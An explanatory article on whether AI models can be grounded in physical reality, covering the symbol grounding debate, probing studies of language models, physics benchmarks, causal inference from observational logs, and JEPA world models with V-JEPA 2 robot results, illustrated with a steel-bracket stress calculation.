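# Grounding AI systems in physical reality: world models, physical constraints and training on a model's own outputs

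## What it means for a model to be grounded in physical reality

In AI research, grounding is a dependable connection between a model's internal states or outputs and the things in the world they are about. The topic comes up most often with large language models, neural networks that learn to continue text. Such a model can write a fluent paragraph about steel, but it has learned about steel only from text, and other models now write a growing share of that text. Engineers want its answers to be correct as well as fluent, so that what they build from those answers works.

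Suppose a workshop asks a chatbot how thick to make a flat steel bracket that is 50 mm wide, sticks out 150 mm from a wall and carries 2 kilonewtons at its tip, roughly the weight of 200 kilograms. The chatbot answers 20 mm. Multiplying the load by the length of the arm gives a bending moment of 300 newton-metres. The greatest stress in a rectangular plate is six times the moment, divided by the width and by the square of the thickness, which for 20 mm comes to 90 megapascals. Common structural steel yields, meaning that it starts to bend permanently, at about 250 megapascals, so the bracket could carry nearly three times this load before yielding. If the chatbot had instead answered 12 mm, in the same confident tone, the stress would be 250 megapascals, and the bracket would reach its limit under the load it was meant to carry.

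The wording of the two answers doesn't show which is safe. To find out, the workshop needs a verifier, a procedure outside the model that accepts or rejects an output. The formula is a quick verifier, but it assumes a rigid wall and a steady load, and it leaves out the bolt hole that someone will drill at the point of highest stress. A simulator, which computes the part's behaviour from the equations of elasticity, can include the hole if the user draws it. Hanging 200 kilograms of sandbags on the finished bracket tests the hole, the bolts and the wall together, but it doesn't test whether they will withstand ten years of vibration.

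### How the model arrives at an answer

A language model answers the bracket question mostly from what it learned through next-token prediction. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), describes the procedure. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model encodes each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. From the vectors so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. The training text will include handbooks and solved exercises on bending, but also forum posts by people who got the formula wrong, and the procedure has no separate signal for which texts are correct.

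Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples that developers choose for a purpose, such as requests paired with good answers. It turns a system that continues any text into one that responds to questions.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, something scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can come from human feedback, usually through a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. It can also come from a program that compares a mathematical result with the known solution or runs code against its tests, in which case the training process includes a verifier. A program could likewise score the bracket answer against the stress formula, but testing brackets with sandbags would be far too slow for the number of trials that training takes.

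Developers train the frontier models of 2026 on images as well as text, and reward them for answers that pass a check. The meaning of "LLM" has broadened accordingly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for large models that process images, computer code and commands to tools, and marks the places where it means language only. The shift beyond text matters for the classic arguments about grounding because the best known of them were aimed at a text-only system.

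### The grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself. AI at the time largely worked by rules that combined symbols according to their shape. People could take the symbols to mean horses or stones, but Harnad called that interpretation "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every look-up leads from one string of unknown characters to another. He noted that people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, but they already have a first language and experience of the world.

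The standard reply was that the symbol system only had to be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this assumed away nearly the whole problem, and he sketched how the connection might work. The system would keep analogue copies of what objects project onto its senses. It would then learn to filter those copies down to the features that reliably distinguish, for example, horses from anything that could be mistaken for one. The names of the resulting categories would be the elementary symbols, and longer descriptions would be built from them. He considered neural networks a natural candidate for the filtering. He thought the sensory copies alone would not be enough to give symbols meaning, since a copy no more means its object than a camera image does.

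Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the same worry to language models. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions, which are what people write, and communicative intents, which are what people are trying to get across and usually concern something outside language. They argued that a system that receives only expressions has no signal from which to learn the intents, however much text it gets.

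In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It handles small talk well. But when the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send back a compliment that fitted similar messages before, because it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. Finally, she writes that a bear is chasing her and that she has some sticks and needs a weapon. Bender and Koller argued that the deception must break down at this point. When they tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

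This has held up poorly as a forecast about chatbots. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult. The argument itself is harder to dismiss, because giving a plausible reply about a catapult is different from producing one that throws, and the workshop wants something closer to a working catapult.

Bender and Koller qualified their 2020 argument in two ways. First, they allowed that a model could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that those data carry the speakers' intent. Their example was program code. A model that sees only the text of programs has no information about what happens when they run, but public code also contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. A learner equipped to recognise those tests would have what they called partial grounding.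 Today's models also get data of this sort, such as paired images and checked answers, so the argument does not transfer to them unchanged. Second, Bender and Koller warned against confusing what a speaker intends with the truth about the world, because speakers make mistakes and sometimes lie. A model with a perfect command of meaning in this sense would know what someone meant in a forum post on brackets, but the formula in the post could still be wrong.

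What would grounding require, then? Coelho Mollo and Millière first separated five things that go by the name:

- a link from a representation to the thing it represents (referential grounding)
- links from words to sensory and motor representations
- links from words to other words
- agreement between speakers on what they are talking about
- links from words to entries in a database

They argued that only referential grounding solves the problem Harnad illustrated with a dictionary, where words are defined only by other words. In their view, each of the other kinds of grounding ties one representation to another without explaining how the second came to be about anything.

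The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for grounding. An internal state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to what it represents, as smoke does to fire. It must also have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. The second condition is needed because an account of representation has to allow for error. Smoke doesn't meet it, so smoke can't misrepresent fire. Neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges do meet it, because evolution kept them for tracking edges. When one fires with no edge present, it misrepresents what is there.

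Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to testimony to meet the first condition. Most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because a chain of other people's reports connects them to it. In the bracket's case, somebody once loaded steel bars until they bent, a handbook printed the results, and the model's training text included the handbook. The second condition is harder to satisfy. A model trained only to predict tokens is scored on how well it predicts the text, regardless of how steel behaves. When developers fine-tune for factual accuracy, however, success depends on the facts, and training preserves some internal states partly because they carry information about the world. This assumes that the people judging the answers can tell which ones are accurate. In their 2026 blog summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add more tentatively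 that prediction alone may be enough in tightly constrained domains. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game does better if it keeps track of the board.

Camera images and a robot body are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. The 2023 version imagines an implant that records everything millions of people sense and do over a lifetime. A model that learned to continue these recordings would connect the word "football" with the sight of the pitch and the movement of the kick, but it would still only be continuing recordings of other people's contact with the world. The newer version puts more weight on robot models whose training ties perception and action to success, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Such training preserves some internal states because they help choose actions that work. This position is fairly close to that of Harnad, who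 also relied on causal contact and a history of interaction. The remaining disagreement is whether that contact can come entirely through other people's writing.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that such a theory doesn't solve anything, because its account of referential grounding is one more description in words, and describing grounding does not ground anything. This seems to ask too much, since a theory does not need to have the property it explains.

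This account has a more practical limit for engineering, because a state can be about brackets and still be wrong about them most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière say outright that accuracy is irrelevant to the question, and give the example of prey animals that keep raising false alarms about predators. So a model can be grounded in their sense even if the 12 mm bracket bends. The definition of grounding at the start requires more than they set out to show, because it includes the word "dependable".

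### State, prediction and law

A dependable answer about the bracket could rest on three kinds of knowledge, which discussions of whether a model "understands physics" often conflate. They are easy to distinguish in an example with two states. The 20 mm bracket is either sound or bent, and a person can hang either 2 or 9 kilonewtons on it. The transition function, P(s' | s, a), gives the probability that the next state is s' if the present state is s and the person takes action a. The figures below are illustrative.

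| Present state (s) | Action (a) | P(sound next) | P(bent next) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | hang 2 kN | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| sound | hang 9 kN | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| bent | hang 2 kN | 0 | 1 |
| bent | hang 9 kN | 0 | 1 |

A state representation is an internal encoding of the current state of things, in this example "sound" or "bent". A system could have one without being able to predict what a load will do. An agent also often receives only a partial observation of the state (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*), so it may have to infer the state from incomplete evidence. An inspector, for example, sees the paint but not the crack beneath it.

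A world model predicts how the state changes, in particular after an action. In the example, the world model is the whole table. The law, which consists of the stress formula and the yield limit of the steel, explains the table. No row covers a load of 5 kilonewtons, so a system that has only the table must guess, whereas the formula gives 225 megapascals, just under the limit. The formula also applies to a thicker plate or, with a different yield limit, to aluminium. Having the law should help with cases that are out of distribution, meaning unlike those on which the model was trained.

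Predicting what will be seen next is also easier than predicting what an action will do. Suppose a workshop hangs 9 kilonewtons only on plates 40 mm thick, and its records list loads and outcomes but not thickness. In these records, heavily loaded brackets always hold. A model could learn this pattern and predict every future entry correctly, yet fail to predict that the 20 mm bracket will bend when somebody hangs 9 kilonewtons on it. Hanging that load is an intervention, which means setting a variable by acting on it rather than observing its value. Zhu similarly distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observations, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to actions.

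People use "world model" loosely enough to cause misunderstandings. In an Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li counts it among the most overloaded terms in AI. Zhu applies it to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions, which would include a bare state representation. Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company that works on such models, said on a podcast that he means something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. His sense is close to the transition function, and it is the one that matters in the workshop, where someone is about to hang something on the bracket.

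### Four views and five questions

Researchers disagree about what should ground a model in physical law and causal structure. Some think text already reflects the world, so a large enough model trained on enough of it will learn what it needs. LeCun and others hold that a model has to learn from sensory data and from the consequences of actions. Others would build known laws, such as the conservation of energy, into the model or its training. Still others would rely on a verifier outside the model to check its answers, and care less about how the model reached them.

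They disagree on five questions. Has a model that predicts accurately learned the law behind its predictions? Does competent action require an internal world model? Does a model trained on its own outputs, or on its own judgements of them, drift away from reality, as in model collapse, where rare cases and accuracy disappear over successive generations? How much can human feedback keep a model grounded when people can judge some answers far better than others? And what has happened when engineers have used these systems on real parts, plants and machines?

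## The view that text and scale are enough

Researchers who think text is enough argue that the physical world shapes what people write. A handbook gives a yield limit for steel because someone tested real bars, and a maintenance log mentions a breakdown because a machine broke down. On this view, a learner can predict such writing better if it models the bars and the machines. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument in 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality". NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), a write-up of a public conversation he had that year, quotes him as saying that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". In a transcript of that conversation, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls the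 text "a projection of the world" and says that such training amounts to "learning a world model".

His argument depends on compression. If the training text contains a few dozen solved bracket exercises, a network can memorise the answers. If it contains a million, with different loads and dimensions, the network needs far fewer parameters to compute the stress from the formula than to memorise the answers. With more data and a larger network, the model should then approximate more closely whatever produced the text.

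Training rewards this only indirectly. The penalty for each token x_t is −log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the text. Any internal procedure that yields those probabilities gets the same score, including a patchwork of shortcuts. The average also hides rare mistakes, which could include a wrong digit in the calculation of whether the bracket bends. Giving the right token a probability of 1% instead of 99% adds about 4.6 to the penalty for that token, but if this happens on one token in a million, the average rises by less than 0.000005.

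The same data can also produce more or less of a world model depending on what the model is trained to predict. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find routes through graphs of 100 nodes. They then compared the networks' internal states at pairs of positions that lead to the same place two steps later, but through different next steps. In networks trained to predict one token ahead, these pairs were hardly more alike than random pairs. Their cosine similarity, a measure on which 1 means the same direction, was higher by 0.03 on random graphs and by about zero on street-like ones. Training on two tokens ahead raised the difference to 0.21 on both types of graph. In a toy version, though, it also strengthened links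 between states that had never followed each other in the data. The effect of the training objective is a difficulty for the view that good next-token prediction is sufficient by itself.

### Who holds the view now

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the view that text and scale are enough in April 2026. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they can reach artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. As evidence, he described a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time and got a solution from OpenAI's model after 12 hours.

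The models Brockman defends handle speech and generate images as well as text, all within the same architecture, and their training includes reinforcement learning. He conceded that OpenAI was making a bet and could miss something as a result. The company had just closed its video generator, Sora, but was continuing the research for robotics.

The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* (2026) counts Adam Brown of Google DeepMind among those who hold this view. Brown compares token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied at enormous scale produces great complexity. However, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, thinks scaling language models won't be enough without further breakthroughs.

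Sutskever has become more cautious. In Patel's second interview with him, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he still described the training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he no longer thought that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He argued that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models still make. His remarks are compatible with the 2023 argument about what text contains, but they cast doubt on whether current training extracts it.

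### Looking inside text-trained models

If predicting text leads a network to model what produced the text, traces of that model should appear in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Researchers look for these traces with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some property from the activations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the usual linear probe to look for the positions of objects. The activations for many prompts form a matrix A, the true positions form a matrix Y, and the probe is the matrix W that minimizes ‖Y − AW‖². If W also predicts positions accurately for new prompts, the activations encode those positions linearly.

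The early landmark was Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. A probe could read from its activations which squares were empty and which player held the others. When the researchers edited the activations to encode a different position, the model's proposed moves changed to suit the edited board. Nanda and colleagues later found that the game state was encoded linearly, as *AdaptiveK* (2025) recounts.

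The editing step makes this stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that the model uses its internal board. That board represents the state of the game, and whether the network has also learned the rules by which that state changes is a separate question. Later tests of Othello models and of a transformer trained on planetary orbits bear on it. Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves determines the position of every disc, whereas a page about a bracket leaves out most facts about the bracket.

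Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied a real language model, Meta's Llama-2, rather than a toy one. Using linear probes, they found representations of where places are and when events happened. According to *AdaptiveK*'s summary, these representations held up when the prompts were reworded, took the same form for different kinds of entity and involved identifiable neurons. This is good evidence that a model can learn something like a map and a timeline from text alone, though neither predicts what happens when somebody acts.

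In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) simulated three masses joined by springs and wrote their positions as digits. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, between 32 and 512 past time steps and had it forecast the third mass's position for the next 32, supplying the true positions of the other two at each step. The forecasts improved with a longer history. The prompt did not include the system's energy, but some components of the model's activations just before each forecast correlated with it. These correlations grew with the length of the history, and the components most correlated with energy also contributed more to the forecast.

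This correlation is suggestive, since nobody had trained the model on this system. But a frictionless system of masses and springs has more energy when the masses swing more widely, so a component that tracked only the size of the swings would also correlate with energy.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, offer a useful way to sort such results. They argue that people read four different claims into a successful probe:

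- the concept can be decoded from the activations
- the activations form a particular shape, such as a circle or a helix
- the shape belongs to that concept and not to a related one
- the model's output depends on the shape

Othello-GPT's editing experiment addresses the last of these. The doubt about energy and the size of the swings concerns the third. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) handled the last two more carefully than most studies. It fitted a spiral to a model's activations for the chemical elements, replaced the real activation in the twentieth layer with one computed from the spiral, and checked which atomic number the model then gave. For comparison, it repeated the replacement with scrambled versions of the geometry. After the replacement, the outputs reflected the cycles of the periodic table.

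### How the models do on physics problems

A model could represent the relevant quantities and still be affected by irrelevant ones. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Confidence Without Cause* by adding a detail that doesn't affect the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer, 36 joules, whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the probability it assigned to that answer was almost three times as high for the smallest floor as for the largest. A program that applied the formula would give the same probability each time.

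Mishra and colleagues built 155 such sets of problems and used algebra software to confirm that the added detail could not affect the answer. They counted a set as sensitive if the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on half of the 140 sets they scored, and Llama-3.1-8B on 22.9%. The largest drops came when the irrelevant number had the right units and was close to the answer. When the correct torque was 6.928 newton-metres, an irrelevant torque of 6.9 cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of more than 20,000. Rounding could explain some of that drop, since a model that switched to answering "6.9" would lose nearly all its probability on "6.928" while being almost right, but it can't explain the floor area example.

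Both models are small and date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The method is still useful for testing those models because it detects when a model relies on irrelevant details, which a count of correct answers would miss.

*NewtPhys* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on scenes governed by Newtonian mechanics. It reports scores of 42.6% for identifying materials and 23.6% to 34.0% for estimating their properties. The gap between the best and worst of the 49 models is more relevant to the argument about scale. It was only 13% on materials and 16% on mechanics, compared with 20 to 50% in the other categories, so whatever made some models better overall helped less with physics. A model can also answer wrongly because it misread the image, so the test doesn't isolate what models have learned from text.

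Evidence from interactive tasks is older and less clear. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a two-player game called FLUX, played on a row of five numbers. On each turn a player doubles or halves one number, and numbers that reach zero disappear. One side tries to shrink the row, while the other tries to push the total above 20. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro won about 11% of 600 games against agents trained by reinforcement learning, which won 79%. The language models lost track of the running total and referred to numbers that were no longer in the row.

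Alaswad and colleagues sensibly present this as an illustration, not as a verdict on language models. The trained agents had practised for 30,000 games, while the language models had only the rules and the current position, and newer systems have since replaced all three. The way the researchers built the agents' simulator also gives some support to the view that text and scale are enough. They had a language model translate the written rules into an executable form, so the text was enough to specify a complete transition function, and a language model could extract it. Current systems that write and run code could in principle build such a simulator themselves and consult it at every move.

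### Seeing and doing

Observations alone don't generally determine the effects of interventions, so the causal objection would apply even if a model predicted its training text perfectly. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of Y after observing X as P(Y | X), and after intervening to set X as P(Y | do(X)). Alaswad and colleagues apply this distinction to language models, which learn from a fixed body of text, and *NICE FACT* (2026) applies it to vision-language models that answer questions about motion.

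Take a machine that is hot on half of all days. On hot days its fan runs 90% of the time and the machine fails 20% of the time. On cool days the figures are 10% and 2%. The fan has no effect on failures at all. Over 1,000 days the log would look like this:

| | Days with fan on | Failures | Days with fan off | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 450 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Cool | 50 | 1 | 450 | 9 |
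| Total | 500 | 91 | 500 | 19 |

The machine fails on 18.2% of the days when the fan is on and on 3.8% of the days when it is off. A model trained on the log would correctly predict more failures when the fan is on. But if somebody sets the fan by hand, regardless of the temperature, the machine fails on 11% of days whether the fan is on or off. Disconnecting the fan because of the pattern in the log would therefore not reduce failures.

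With the temperature on record, a careful reader can get the right answer from the log alone. The method is to take the failure rate at each temperature and weight it by how common that temperature is:

P(fail | do(fan on)) = 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.11

This works only for a reader who already knows that heat turns on the fan. Suppose instead that a timer runs the fan on half of all days, and that the fan draws in hot air from a nearby furnace. The machine is then hot on 90% of the days with the fan on and 10% of the days with it off, and its failure rates when hot and when cool are the same as before. This machine produces the same table, but switching its fan on by hand raises the failure rate to 18.2%, and switching it off lowers the rate to 3.8%. Setting the fan by coin toss for a few months would distinguish the two machines, even though a million more days of records would not.

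### What text can teach about causes

Lampinen and co-authors pointed out in 2023 that text includes records of people's interventions as well as passive observations, since people write down what they did and what happened next. If some entries in the log read "switched the fan on by coin toss" and others only "fan on", a model has to give failure a probability of 11% after the first kind and 18.2% after the second to predict both well. Nothing in next-token training prevents the model from learning this difference, even though it only observes the interventions through text.

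The reply refutes the strong form of the objection, that a model trained on text cannot learn the effects of actions. It also works for the choice between the two machines. Thousands of manuals describe a thermostat that starts the fan when a machine gets hot, and hardly any describe a fan that blows in furnace air. A model trained on them has good reason to prefer the first explanation, and it could never get that reason from the log. A model trained on many experimental reports may even learn how to set up a test, though it would have to be able to act to use that knowledge.

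The reply is weaker for ordinary reports of actions, since people seldom act at random. If operators switch the fan on by hand mostly when the machine feels hot, nine times out of ten, failure again follows 18.2% of the time, and the phrase "switched on by hand" no longer marks an intervention in Pearl's sense. People also choose what to write about. If they report every failure but only one uneventful day in ten, their reports on 1,000 days would cover 110 failures and 89 days without one, a failure rate of 55% for a machine whose real rate is 11%. Published controlled experiments avoid the first problem and reduce the second. They exist for common steels and widely used drugs, but probably not for an old machine with a rewired fan.

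Another difficulty is that the same sentence can describe many different situations. "The bracket held" is true of the 20 mm bracket and of one that nearly yielded. Alaswad and colleagues argue that more text may not resolve such ambiguity without a suitable inductive bias, meaning a tendency in the learner to favor one kind of rule when the data allow several.

They also suggest that text reliably conveys causal relations, the order of events, intentions and norms, but is poor at conveying simultaneous events, what people privately perceive, and exact quantities such as speeds, distances and forces. Their example, "He dropped the glass, and it shattered", gives the cause and the effect but not the height or the speed of impact. Models that learn from text should therefore be better at identifying what affects what than at estimating the size of the effect.

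Alaswad and colleagues argue for this without measuring it. It seems right for stories and conversation, but less so for the handbooks, data tables and program code that models also train on, which contain many exact numbers. The claim about perception may also be too pessimistic. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) found structure for colour, pitch, taste and emotion in the middle layers of language models, though it faded in later ones. The gap in *NewtPhys* between naming a material and estimating its properties fits the suggestion about quantities. However, that test used images, and the two kinds of question may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

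The fan example shows why the split would matter in practice. A model can learn from manuals that heat starts the fan, which it cannot learn from the log. The failure rates of 20% and 2% are specific to one machine, so unless somebody has written them down, they have to be measured on that machine.

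## The view that a model must learn by sensing and acting

LeCun and Li think most physical knowledge is never written down. People rarely describe how far a cup can tip before it falls, because their readers have handled cups. In a June 2026 essay quoted by ABC News, Li writes that world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", including how objects respond to force. In the same news story, Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers picking up a coffee mug much more complex than predicting the next word, because it depends on the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact between hand and cup.

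LeCun also argues from quantity. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he told a conference in Paris in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He has given the arithmetic in talks since 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry very roughly 2 megabytes per second, which makes

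16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is about as much data as the text on which developers trained a large language model at the time.

The number of bytes in a signal is a poor measure of how much can be learned from it. Most of what the eye sends in one second repeats the second before, while one page of a handbook can summarize years of tests on steel. LeCun replies that a learner needs the repetition, since it can predict one part of a signal from another only if the two are related. Children born blind also learn that cups fall and doors swing, which is harder for him to answer. Because they learn this by touching and moving things, their example counts against the emphasis on vision but supports the broader claim about learning by acting.

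The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes LeCun as granting that language models are becoming very good at writing code and have many uses, but saying they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagrees with part of this. She told Scientific American, for *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, that a language model "already has a very good world model", though nobody understands how it works. She thinks it lacks the ability to take in a stream of new observations and update on them. For example, a model that learned about steel from handbooks doesn't know that somebody drilled a hole in a bracket this morning.

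### Where AMI Labs and World Labs stand

LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), is in Paris and hopes to work with manufacturers and other industrial firms. By March 2026 investors had put in $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, although LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out that the company had neither a product nor a research result of its own. In September a co-founder, Michael Rabbat, told a conference panel that AMI was still doing research, and he later wrote that it planned no announcements about products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. So the public evidence for LeCun's approach comes from work at Meta and in universities.

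Li's company, World Labs, makes Marble, software that builds three-dimensional scenes users can explore. In September 2026 the company introduced a new model, Atlas. The chipmaker AMD agreed that month to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in shares and completed the purchase in November, as Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reports. Li became AMD's chief scientist, and her team is continuing its research there. She had argued that World Labs needed to get "closer to the hardware", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*.

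Atlas takes in text, images, video and 3D data, and it attaches each image to a position in space. When a user specifies a camera position, the model generates the view from there. In one example from World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model generated an aerial view of a house and garden. From one photograph taken on the ground, it reproduced the garden and invented everything else. With a second photograph it also reproduced the cottage next to the garden, and with a third it reproduced the main house.

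World Labs ran the published comparisons with rival models itself. Diario TI's *World Labs presenta Atlas, un modelo de IA* notes that in the camera-control test, Atlas received the camera's path as exact geometry while its rivals got a description in words. Moving a camera changes the view but not the scene, so success depends on knowing the shape of things. Such a test also could not show whether the model can predict that a bracket will bend under a load.

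### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture learns

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which LeCun proposed in 2022 as a design for a world model. Suppose a camera films the 20 mm bracket while someone hangs a load on it. If a model predicts the next image pixel by pixel, every flicker of the lamp or speck of dust it gets wrong adds to its error. A JEPA instead predicts an encoding of the next image, and the encoding can leave out such details.

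For a present image x_t, an action a_t and the next image x_{t+1}, training goes as follows:

1. An encoder E turns the present image into a list of numbers, z_t = E(x_t).
2. A second encoder Ē, usually a slowly updated copy of the first, turns the next image into z_{t+1} = Ē(x_{t+1}).
3. A predictor P takes the present encoding and the action and computes a guess, ẑ_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t).
4. The training algorithm adjusts E and P to reduce the difference ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖.

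A model can reach zero error under this recipe without learning anything useful. If the encoder gives every image the same list of numbers c, the predictor only has to output c, and the difference is zero whatever happens to the bracket. The model then can't distinguish a sound bracket from a bent one. Researchers call this representation collapse, which is a different problem from the model collapse that can follow from training on generated data. A model that predicts pixels can't reach zero error this way, because it has to match the next image the camera records.

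One remedy is to penalise encodings that don't vary. VICReg, a method LeCun helped to develop, measures the standard deviation s of each number in the encoding over a batch of images and adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − s). A constant encoding has s = 0, so every number incurs the full penalty of 1. If half the brackets in the batch are sound and encoded as +1, and the other half are bent and encoded as −1, then s = 1 and the penalty is zero. The encoder could still avoid this penalty by repeating the same fact in every position of the encoding, so VICReg also penalises correlations between positions.

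Another remedy is to update the second encoder, Ē, only by moving it a small way towards E after each step. Because the algorithm never adjusts Ē directly to reduce the prediction error, it can't simply move the target to match the prediction. The constant solution would still score perfectly, but in practice training tends not to reach it. A newer method, LeJEPA, instead pushes the encodings of all images, taken together, towards a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in every direction.

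These penalties can cause collapse if they are weighted too heavily. Fang (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, trained a small model on the random movements of an agent in a grid world. Like a JEPA, the model predicted the next encoding from the present one and the action, but it had a penalty that pulled the encoding of each single image towards the same bell curve. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a probe could read the agent's direction from the encoding 61.3% of the time after 25,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, all the encodings had become identical and the probe's accuracy had fallen to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A weight of 0.001 prevented this collapse, and accuracy stayed at about 65%, modestly above the 54.7% reached with an untrained encoder.

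Preventing collapse doesn't ensure that the encoding keeps the important details. Training rewards an encoder for dropping whatever is hard to predict, which can include details that matter. For example, a hairline crack next to a bolt hole takes up a few pixels and appears without warning, so an encoder might discard it along with irrelevant details such as dust.

### Planning with predicted consequences

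A trained predictor lets an agent compare actions before taking any. The agent encodes an image of the goal, such as the cup on the shelf, as z_g. It proposes many sequences of actions, runs the predictor forward through each, and measures how far the last predicted encoding is from z_g. Usually it then proposes new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats this a few times. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then takes a new image and plans again.

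An example with positions instead of encodings shows why the robot stops after one action and plans again. Suppose its gripper is 10 cm to the left of a cup and can move up to 5 cm at a time. The model predicts that the sequence (right 5, right 5) ends at the cup, while (right 5, left 5) and (left 5, right 5) end 10 cm away. The gripper moves right, but slips and covers only 4 cm. Continuing with the old plan would leave it 1 cm short. After observing the new position, the robot plans moves of 5 cm and then 1 cm to cover the remaining 6 cm.

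### V-JEPA 2 and its successors

The main test of this approach on real robots is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the encodings of the hidden parts. This stage involved no actions. Then they froze the encoder and trained a predictor that takes actions into account, using less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings from DROID, a public collection of 350 hours.

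The researchers then ran the model on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, an open model that maps images and goals directly to movements. Octo had learned from far more robot data. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) puts its pretraining at 800,000 recorded trajectories. Each arm attempted each task ten times, so every figure below is based on 20 attempts.

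| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The advantage over Octo is too large to be chance, but the individual success rates are imprecise. With 13 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 43% and 82%. People also helped with the longer tasks by supplying images of intermediate goals, such as the gripper already holding the cup. That may be why the arms did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

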